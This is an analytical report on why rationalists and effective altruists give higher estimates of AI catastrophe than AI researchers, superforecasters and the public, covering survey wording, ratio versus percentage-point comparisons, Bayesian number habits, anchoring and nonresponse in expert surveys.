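# Number habits and survey design in the gap between rationalist or effective altruist and outside estimates of AI catastrophe

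## How large is the gap, and what would show that it comes from how people are asked?

Since around the turn of the century, a small number of writers and researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. Much of that argument developed in two overlapping movements. Rationalists, many of whom met through the website LessWrong, try to improve their own reasoning, often by treating beliefs as probabilities. Effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them have concluded that reducing the risk from AI is among the best ways to do it. The movements share members, funders and habits of speech, and a good part of the AI safety field came out of them. This report uses "the community" to mean people who identify with or work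 in either movement, including much of the AI safety field.

Rationalists and effective altruists often state a p(doom), their probability that AI causes extinction or some comparable disaster. Their estimates are usually well above those of other people who answer similar questions. Different beliefs about AI are the obvious explanation, but some of the gap could come from number habits and survey design. Members of the community have long practice at putting percentages on unprecedented events, while outsiders may round or decline to answer. The surveys that people compare also differ in their questions and answer formats.

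The outsiders fall into three groups. The first is AI researchers in general, meaning people who publish at the main AI conferences and journals, whatever they think about risk. The second is superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on events within a year or two. The third is the general public, whom pollsters often ask to describe risk in words rather than percentages. In a Politico poll that Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported in September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI leads to human extinction. That result can't be reliably converted into a median probability.

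Ideally, we would compare people's credences, their degrees of belief in a claim expressed as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 10% should think a bet at nine to one about fair. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so surveyors get a number through an elicitation, a procedure that includes the wording of the question, the answer scale and any examples given. An elicitation artifact is a feature of the answer that comes from this procedure rather than from the person's belief. Many artifacts are harmless here because they push everybody's answers the same way. Only a differential artifact, one that affects one group more than another, can create or hide a gap.

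### The reported figures

The most recent figure for the community comes from February 2026. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, 59 attendees gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 and agreed to share their answers. (Disempowerment means that humans lose control of the future, whether or not they survive.) The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. Most of these respondents have built careers on the premise that the risk is serious, so ordinary rationalists and effective altruists may well give lower numbers.

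The standard source on the views of AI researchers at large is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explained in *FAQ* (2025) that in 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues, with an invitation that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported their estimates of the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 people who answered the plainest of several wordings of this question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

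A newer round exists. AI Impacts collected it in December 2024 and did not release the results until September 2026. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it drew a little over half as many respondents as the 2023 round. The Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gave the result for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment as a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, from 1,489 answers. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, as Hanania noted in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

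The median doubled while the mean barely moved, so the doubling may exaggerate how much researchers' views changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median tends to jump from 5% to 10% rather than land in between. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the plainest wording had already answered 10% or higher. If another three or four researchers in every hundred had raised their answer to 10%, the median would have doubled that year.

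For superforecasters the usual figure is older. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, from June to October 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. On the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues recount in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. (The XPT's experts were a mixed group that included many people from the community, so they cannot stand in for AI researchers at large.)

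The same institute now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and in May and June 2026 it asked the panel about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines catastrophe as the loss of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 *Bloomberg* article gives the overall medians for a catastrophe caused by AI.

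| Who answered | When | Outcome and horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, summit survey | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, no cause named | 25% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent severe disempowerment | 10% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent severe disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% |
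| AI experts, XPT | June to October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, XPT | June to October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, LEAP | May and June 2026 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die) by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP | May and June 2026 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die) by 2100 | 2.4% |

There does seem to be a gap. Nobody in the summit sample gave an estimate below 5%, the researchers' median in 2023. But the groups overlap, since a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 round were at or above the summit's median. The community's median is also only two and a half times the researchers' median in that round. The gap between the community and the superforecasters is much larger.

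It is also the least trustworthy gap, because the surveys asked different questions. The summit's question named no cause, and one respondent explained that most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 2023 ESPAI question named AI but set no deadline. The XPT's question covered only extinction, while the summit's also counted a future in which people live on under the control of machines. The community's 25% is 66 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. It is 25 times their median of 1% for extinction from all causes, and even that comparison includes disempowerment on the community's side only. The two sets of answers are also separated by more than three years of AI progress.

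A smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), took its first question from ESPAI and put it to an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the 5% from the researchers ESPAI surveyed. The study lists several likely reasons. The audience had chosen to come and was a different population, and more than two years had passed. The question also had an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and people ticked a band instead of typing a number as the researchers had. Each of these could account for some of the difference, but nobody can tell afterward how much each contributed.

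### Percentage points and ratios

Even with perfectly matched questions, the size of the gap would depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or ratios. Taken at face value, the medians are 25% for the community, 5% for AI researchers at large and 0.38% for the superforecasters. In percentage points, the researchers are closer to the superforecasters, at 4.6 points above them and 20 below the community, so they look like sceptics. In ratios, they are closer to the community, whose median is 5 times theirs, while theirs is 13 times the superforecasters', so they look more like moderate members of the community. The two measures still disagree if the 10% figure from 2024 is used for the researchers, since the distances become 15 points from the community and 9.6 from the superforecasters, while the ratios become 2.5 and 26.

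Both measures have their uses. A planner who multiplies probabilities by stakes cares about points, because 20 extra points of extinction risk add the same expected loss wherever one starts. Ratios say more about how far apart two people are in what they make of the evidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds. To move from 0.38% to 5%, someone would need evidence about 14 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, whereas the move from 5% to 25% takes evidence with a factor of only about 6. (Strictly it is the ratio of odds that matters here. For small probabilities it is nearly the same as the ratio of probabilities, and at 25% against 5% it is 6.3 instead of 5.)

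The choice between percentage points and ratios also affects published conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that experts and superforecasters in the XPT were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war "in percentage point terms". For extinction by 2100 from nuclear war, the domain experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, a difference of about half a point, compared with 2.6 points for AI. But the ratios between the two groups' medians were nearly the same, at 7.4 for nuclear war and 7.9 for AI. Measured by ratios, much of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters in 2022 may not have been specific to AI.

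LEAP's median estimates of catastrophe are 0.3% among experts and 0.1% among superforecasters for 2030, 2% and 0.88% for 2050, and 5% and 2.4% for 2100. From 2030 to 2100, the gap grows from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points but the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1, so whether the groups diverge or converge depends on the measure.

Ratios are better than percentage-point gaps for tracing artifacts because the suspected errors are mostly errors of scale. A respondent who types 5 but would have chosen 0.5 after more thought is off by a factor of ten. Ratios are also unaffected by a distortion that scales every group's answers equally. If some feature of a question halves everyone's answer, 25% and 5% become 12.5% and 2.5%. The ratio is still 5, but the gap falls from 20 points to 10 even though the underlying difference between the groups hasn't changed.

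### Keeping account of distortions

Suppose each group's reported median equals its true median multiplied by some factor that the format introduces. "True" here means the credence that people would report under a procedure that added nothing of its own. Dividing the community's figure by the outsiders' and taking logarithms gives a simple rule:

log (reported ratio) = log (true ratio) + community's distortion − outsiders' distortion

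Each group's distortion is the logarithm of that group's factor. It is zero if the format doesn't change answers, positive if the format raises them and negative if it lowers them.

The rule assumes that a format shifts everyone in a group alike, which is surely false in detail. A person who has said 30% for years may ignore a hint that moves someone else in the group from 0.01% to 5%. Some respondents probably have no definite credence until someone asks for one, so their "true" figure is partly a fiction. The rule also can't handle an answer of zero, which has no logarithm, though medians avoid the problem as long as fewer than half of a group answer zero. Still, the rule is good enough for working out the direction of an effect, which is easy to get wrong.

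Suppose outsiders really believe the probability of AI catastrophe is 0.5%, but a percentage scale raises their answers to 5%. Community members have already thought about the question and answer 25% on any scale. The reported ratio between the groups is then 5, while the true ratio is 50. In base-10 logarithms, the reported gap of 0.7 equals the true gap of 1.7, plus a community distortion of 0, minus an outsider distortion of 1. The percentage scale has a large effect in this case, and it hides most of the disagreement.

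A question format can create the gap only if it inflates the community's answers more than the outsiders', or deflates the outsiders' more. Critics of high p(doom) figures often point out that percentage scales may inflate small probabilities, and they seem to expect that a better scale would make the alarm go away. A better scale might lower everyone's numbers, but if it lowered the outsiders' more than the community's, the gap would widen.

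On paper, a change in how the question is asked could also erase the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute found in a survey of the public that estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when people saw examples of rare events and then answered in the form "a 1-in-X chance". A commenter on the XPT announcement wondered what the same change would do to the tournament's participants, and supposed for the sake of argument that it lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The reported ratio between AI experts and superforecasters was 7.9, or 0.9 in base-10 logarithms. If the 1-in-X answers are the true ones, subtracting the experts' distortion of 4 and adding the superforecasters' distortion of 3 gives a true figure of −0.1. The experts' estimate would be 0.0003% and the superforecasters' 0.00038%, which very slightly reverses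 the gap.

Nobody had measured those shifts, and the commenter did not claim otherwise. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity, guessed that the format mattered less for tournament participants than for the public, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That guess seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether the format would shift the experts' estimates or the superforecasters' estimates more, and the size of the gap depends on that difference.

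### The experiment that would settle it

To learn whether a format creates or hides part of the gap, an experiment would have to vary only the format within both groups. The experimenters would recruit members of the community and a group of outsiders in the same weeks, and ask everyone about the same outcome with the same deadline. Within each group, they would randomly assign each person one of two formats, such as a plain percentage box or a 1-in-X blank with examples. This would give four medians, and so one ratio between the groups for each format.

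If the ratio of community to outside estimates is the same in both formats, the choice between those two formats does not affect the gap, even if it changes the estimates themselves. Suppose the community and outsiders give 25% and 5% in the percentage box, and the equivalent of 0.25% and 0.05% in the 1-in-X blank. Both estimates are a hundred times lower in the blank, but the community's is still five times the outsiders'. If the blank instead yielded 20% and 0.05%, the ratio would be 400, and the percentage box would understate the disagreement. If it yielded 0.25% and 0.2%, the ratio would be only 1.25, and nearly all of the gap would depend on using the percentage box.

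Subtracting the accounting rule for one format from the rule for the other cancels the true ratio, which appears in both, and leaves the difference in how unequally the two formats affect the groups' answers. The experiment could therefore establish that the format matters for the gap, and by how much, but it could not show which format comes closer to what people believe. That would take further argument, for example about which answers fit better with the same people's other judgements or with bets they would accept.

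Existing studies use parts of this design. Grace's team randomly assigns researchers different wordings of the extinction question, which is the right method, but does so within only one group. The XPT and LEAP ask experts and superforecasters the same questions. This removes differences in wording between the groups, but a shared format could still affect one group more than the other.

Small samples are also a practical obstacle. For the 88 XPT superforecasters who answered the question on extinction from AI, Grace and colleagues give the median a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. For the AI experts, the interval is 0.49% to 10%. If the organisers had split those superforecasters between two formats, the format would have had to shift their median roughly sevenfold, by my approximate calculation, to be distinguishable from chance. The 59 summit respondents would have made two groups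 of about thirty. With samples of that size, researchers could detect a distortion of several orders of magnitude, like the one in the public survey, but they would miss a format effect that only doubled or halved the gap.

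## Why do rationalists and effective altruists put numbers on such events, and does the habit raise the numbers?

The community's habit of putting numbers on such events rests on a view of probability that many outsiders do not hold. Most people learn at school that a probability is a frequency. If someone keeps drawing balls from an urn of 400 white and 600 black, for example, about 40% come out white. Nobody can repeat this century many times and count how often humanity goes extinct, so on this view a probability of extinction makes little sense. Rationalists and most effective altruists follow the Bayesian tradition, which treats probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief. On that view, any claim that someone can partly believe can have a probability, even if it concerns an event that has never happened.

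The classic argument for holding beliefs in this form uses bets. Suppose someone is 10% confident that a catastrophe will happen and 95% confident that it won't. They would pay a bookmaker 10p for a ticket worth £1 if the catastrophe happens, and 95p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so if they buy both, they spend £1.05 to receive £1. Only people whose beliefs obey the rules of probability are safe from this trick. But the argument doesn't help anyone choose the number, since 0.1% and 99.9% are as safe as 10% and 90%.

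The community relies on practice to choose probabilities well. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and anyone can check this by recording a few hundred predictions and counting how many came true at each probability.

Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, argued in an early Slate Star Codex essay, *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, that Bayesianism is a real theory of knowledge as well as a branch of statistics. He defends the number habit itself in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which starts from ordinary language. Engineers might report that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, but the same phrase fits reaching Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. Inventing more phrases to tell these apart leads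 to a percentage scale with worse labels, so Alexander would have the engineers say 5% if that is what they think.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount how a vague phrase misled President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

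Alexander also denies that giving a probability is a claim to know much about the event. Someone can give a 50% chance of heads for both a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction, despite knowing much less about the second. Likewise, "no" is a fine answer both to a question that dozens of studies have settled and to one that nobody has thought worth studying. People who want to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

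Effective altruists also want estimates they can use in calculations, which a word like "possible" does not allow. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the movement's habits of thought, notes that its members sometimes use explicit probabilities in decisions and treat them as something like a literal representation of their uncertainty. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example from a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, who is founding an AI safety institute. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

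### The objection that nothing supports these numbers

The best-known objection comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, but they argue that nobody has a good way of estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and that governments owe people a justification for the burdens they impose on them.

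A forecaster could justify a number from past cases, as an insurer does with drivers. This requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but they can't learn much from either about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also justify a number with a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often larger ones occur, but AI has no comparable model. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which outsiders might still trust from someone with a good record.

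Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record wouldn't help either. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another knows just as much but never reports less than 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk, sometimes by orders of magnitude. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and the error there barely affects the score. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

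Those figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions they get outweighs skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels. With a floor of ε, the better forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic rule and the variance of the difference in scores are both about ε²/4 per question. The number of questions needed is therefore roughly 2.7 divided by ε²/4, or 108,000 for a floor of 1%. The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard errors that 95% confidence requires. If every question concerned a risk below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Existing tournaments are much too small and too varied to expose people who exaggerate rare risks, but a tournament designed to do so might succeed.

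*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has a new project collecting forecasts of AI disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters may happen often enough to check the forecasts, though skill at predicting them might not carry over to predicting extinction.

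The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that policy rests on guesses anyway. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that decisions such as raising the minimum wage or cutting nuclear stockpiles depend on beliefs about what will follow. A government that leaves AI development alone is also acting on a belief about the risk, and nobody can challenge that belief unless someone states it. A reader objected to Narayanan and Kapoor that they, too, judge the probability of an unprecedented event when they call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", and that if uncertainty disqualifies alarming guesses, it should disqualify reassuring ones too. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus added, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that explicit forecasts let people track who has been right about AI progress.

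These replies justify writing the guess down, but they don't make it a good guess. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept them and still refuse to restrict anybody's freedom because of a 10% estimate. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesian epistemology, but this doesn't answer their argument, because they do not object to subjective probabilities in principle.

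Their argument is relevant to the gap even if one rejects its policy conclusion. Election forecasters who always favour the incumbent discover their error after a few elections, but nothing similar corrects a group whose estimates of AI extinction are ten times too high or too low. Habits and social pressure can therefore affect these estimates more than they could on most topics.

### What research on precision shows

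The best evidence that subjective percentages carry information comes from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament team that produced the first superforecasters. Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 of its forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band, as if the forecaster had used a phrase like "likely" instead of a number, and measured how much this worsened the Brier score, a measure of forecast error.

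Rounding forecasts to three bands, comparable to low, medium and high confidence, made the average score 12% worse, and rounding to two made it 31% worse. Superforecasters' average score became 40% worse with seven equal bands and 236% worse with three. These percentages are large partly because the superforecasters' errors were so small to begin with. Training and the number of questions answered predicted who gained from precision, but education and numeracy did not. A later paper, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), found that two minutes of training significantly improved national security officials' judgements. The habit can therefore be taught, and it is worth learning for questions like these.

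At the low end of the scale the results are less encouraging. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast from 0 to 14% to the middle of that band, the median error for forecasters as a whole became slightly smaller. For superforecasters it grew by 32%. Small percentages therefore meant something when superforecasters gave them, but less reliably when other people did, and the outsiders' estimates of AI extinction are all in that band. (The band would also swallow the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' 5% and 10% whole, so a seven-word scale would make those two groups look identical.)

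The questions were also short-range. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the end of the century is about 350 times as far away. Friedman and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts several years ahead.

### How the habit could raise the numbers

Writing a belief as a percentage doesn't seem to raise it by itself. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked national security officials and paid online respondents 35 questions about foreign policy, randomly assigning them to answer in percentages or in seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certainly". People using percentages gave more extreme answers at both ends. The officials' answers averaged 26 points from 50% with numbers and 19 with phrases. For events people considered unlikely, numbers therefore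 produced lower answers. The percentages were also less accurate, but among the better half of respondents the loss was too small to distinguish from chance, so it may mostly affect people with little skill or motivation. The experiment can't settle the matter for AI, because "remote" covered everything from 0 to 14%.

If the habit raises the community's numbers, then, it probably does so less directly. There are at least four ways it might.

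People in the habit of estimating probabilities answer questions that others leave blank. If this were the habit's only effect, nearly everyone in the community would give a number and fewer outsiders would, since some researchers refuse to, but the outsiders who did answer would give much the same figures as the community. The medians could differ only if people who don't answer hold different views from those who do. If the outsiders who don't answer mostly think the risk is negligible, leaving them out raises the outside median and hides part of the gap.

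The habit may also make people more comfortable giving middling probabilities. Someone who never assigns probabilities may feel that the only sensible answers about an event as strange as human extinction are "no" and "I don't know", while someone who assigns them every week can comfortably say 15%. If so, the community should give higher numbers than outsiders for all kinds of speculative events, not just those involving AI. But practice also makes people more comfortable giving tiny probabilities. In the same essay, Alexander gives 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100, 66% for a Mars landing before 2050, and 0.001% for vaccines causing autism. It isn't obvious that someone with this habit would give numbers that are too high on average.

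A third possibility is that constant talk of p(doom) supplies anchors, figures that people start from and adjust too little. The term began as an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, and now everyone in the AI world "has their number". If anchors matter, the community's answers should cluster near the commonly quoted figures, and newcomers should drift toward them even without hearing new arguments. The effect should also be limited to estimates about AI.

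There are some signs of anchoring. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI and called it "a very radical claim". The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, which had been working with a range of 7% to 35%. In 2026, superforecasters gave 2.4% for a roughly comparable outcome, so an estimate that looked radical inside the community would have been unremarkable among them. The community's answers are also close together. The middle half of the summit attendees' estimates spanned a factor of less than 4, against a factor of 25 for AI researchers in the 2024 survey. Anchoring would produce that pattern, but people who have read the same arguments and attend the same meeting because those arguments convinced them would produce it too.

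Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has also become a way to signal identity and commitment in AI safety circles. If so, people should give higher figures under their own names than on anonymous forms, and those with low figures should tend to keep quiet. Figures should also rise more with involvement in the community than with technical knowledge. Not every worried writer wants to send this signal. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* professes to "detest" the p(doom) meme.

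An anchor or a wish to belong may change what people believe as well as what they say, so these effects should not all be treated as artifacts of how a survey elicits answers. Someone who picked up a 20% estimate from friends might be willing to bet at those odds. The gap would then be a real difference in belief, though one with a poor basis, and redesigning the survey would not remove it.

### Superforecasters have the habit too

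Putting numbers on strange events does not seem to be enough by itself to produce high estimates. Superforecasters have stated and revised far more probabilities than most people ever will, with organisers scoring the results, yet their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI in 2022 was far below the AI researchers' figure a year later.

Superforecasters give low estimates despite some pressures to give higher ones. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, which Narayanan and Kapoor think gives unsure forecasters a reason to report the upper part of their range. Even a sound scoring rule rewards people for reporting the mean of the risks they consider plausible. Someone who gives equal weight to risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% should report about 3.4%, although their middle value is 0.1%. Narayanan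 and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. If these pressures affect superforecasters, they haven't been strong enough to bring their estimates close to those of rationalists and effective altruists.

Still, superforecasters may be a poor control group, because they learned the habit on short-range geopolitical questions. Friedman and colleagues describe a one-hour course that the Good Judgment Project gave some of its forecasters on base rates (how often events of a given kind happen), cognitive biases and extrapolating trends. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that such training improved accuracy. Most things stay as they are over two or three months, so a forecaster who starts from the base rate and moves a little usually does well. The base rate for human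 extinction is zero in recorded history. If advanced AI is a break with the past, people with this training will give numbers that are too low, and the comparison will make the community's estimates look more inflated than they are.

Alexander similarly argues that the starting probability should be low, because the world has survived for a very long time and most technologies don't destroy it. Arguments about AI then lead him to raise his estimate much further than superforecasters usually do. But he also holds that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, a claim that the podcast episode *contra scott alexander on probability* (2024) attacked as "insane".

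The 50% rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the future. It gives destruction and survival half each, but if the possible outcomes are extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, it gives each a third. Applied separately to ten unfamiliar technologies, it would give humanity a 1-in-1,024 chance of surviving them all. Alexander doesn't stop at 50%, because he thinks everyone has some relevant knowledge. But people tend to adjust too little from their starting point, so someone who starts at 50% and argues downward will probably finish higher than someone who starts near zero and argues upward.

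I find the base-rate reply fairly persuasive as a reason to distrust the superforecasters' exact figure, but it gives little support to the idea that putting numbers on estimates raises them. It attributes the difference to where people start and how far they let an argument move them, and that difference would exist even if nobody used percentages. The comparison also doesn't rule out anchoring or the use of estimates to signal group membership, because superforecasters earned their reputations by forecasting elections and wars, where a high p(doom) brings no social approval.

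### How outsiders read the numbers in September 2026

In September 2026, a very large number of outsiders were exposed at once to the community's way of talking about AI risk. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%.

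Many people took this as a safety warning. Axios described AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" and imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) made the same comparison with cars. The comparison is unfair in one sense, because engineers get failure rates by counting failures, which nobody can do for extinction. But the community has little ground to object, since Alexander asks readers to treat his 20% exactly as they would any other probability. Anyone who treats Hubinger's 10% that way should be at least as alarmed as a passenger on one of those aircraft.

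Axios also reported that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If some speakers mean this, their 10% is closer to "I can't rule this out, and it worries me" than to a probability they would bet on, and a survey that records it as 10% may overstate that probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish the probability someone assigns to an event from the confidence that the estimate deserves. Someone who hears only a p(doom) figure has to guess how much confidence it deserves.

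Other readers heard a claim to expertise. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that journalists and other non-technical people hear 10% from a senior safety researcher and assume that data or a model lies behind it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thought that the figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. (The same article moved Hubinger's deadline from a decade away to 2030, so the precision did not survive the retelling.)

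Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested a version of this worry in the same 2017 study. They gave people fictional plans for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a military aid mission, and stated the chances either in words or in percentages. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see percentages should be more willing to act and less interested in gathering more information. Instead, online respondents who saw percentages supported the plans less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and percentages made respondents more willing to wait for information. In the larger sample of officials, the drop in support was too small to distinguish from chance. In this study, percentages did not make respondents more credulous, but the plans involved familiar risks, and respondents had no reason to suspect the analysts of marketing.

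Plenty of people in 2026 gave the number no weight. Xataka's *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* told Spanish readers that the 10% meant absolutely nothing and could as well be 90% or 0%. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* caricatured a strange niche community where one person is "an under 10% guy" and another is proudly above 50%. Harford wondered whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates was a way to avoid serious conversation about AI. A political scientist in Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, though, said anyone may put a number on the risk as long as everybody understands it as subjective confidence.

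Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay during the dispute as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). In the new preface, which is milder than the title, they approve of quantitative forecasting in general, mention that Narayanan advises the LEAP expert panel, and say they are not trying to stop safety advocates from talking in probabilities. They want the people who hear these figures, especially policymakers, to know that no validated model produced them.

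The dispute also complicates later surveys. Before September 2026, p(doom) talk would have anchored mainly the estimates of rationalists and effective altruists. Now many outsiders have heard "10%" from someone at a leading AI company, and some will repeat it when a pollster asks. Others will have learned to see any such number as the mark of a group they don't belong to, and may answer lower than before or not at all. If the gap between community and outside estimates changes after that month, the change could reflect what people heard about the numbers as much as anything they learned about AI.

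## Who declines to give a number, and how does that move the averages?

A median covers only the people who answer. Some people refuse the whole survey, some take it but skip the question about extinction, and some give up before they reach that question. Organisers can count those who skip or give up and see how far they got, but they know much less about those who never opened the form.

How much missing answers shift the averages depends on why people didn't respond. Researchers who ignore every survey because they are busy probably bias the results little. Those who decline because they find talk of extinction absurd would have pulled the median down. The effect of losing those who think nobody can justify such a number is harder to predict, because their objection is about probability and they may be either calm or frightened about AI.

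### Refusals in the 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known refusal came from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that he was invited to take the 2023 ESPAI, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher expects. He said almost any answer to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. He would rather see funding for a careful analysis of each risk.

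These objections suggest that Dietterich would have given a low number, but they don't establish it. Someone could put the risk at 10% and still find the questions loaded.

Critics of the survey don't always refuse to take it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered it, so his responses are in the averages, but he later regretted taking part because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond, but only because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking for more work.

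Grace responded to the charge of bias in 2025, and her journal paper with colleagues gives the supporting counts. The team had 18,459 working email addresses.

| Where people stopped | Number | Share | What they could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the survey | 15,189 | 82% | The invitation, with the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys |
| Opened it but answered nothing | 492 | 3% | At most the first three pages |
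| Answered something but did not finish | 128 | 1% | Part of the survey |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14% | Every question assigned to them |

Skipped questions hardly affect this survey's results. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question. Few respondents objected to giving numbers. Of almost 18,000 answers about when AI would reach various milestones, the team discarded 21 because they contained no numerical probability and another 568 because they were incomplete, about 3% in all.

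Dropping out hardly matters either, since 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Grace worked out the worst case for the extinction questions, in which the 5% who left early were the least worried people in the sample, and the 5% who reached the questions but skipped them were the least worried of the rest. The true median would then sit at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

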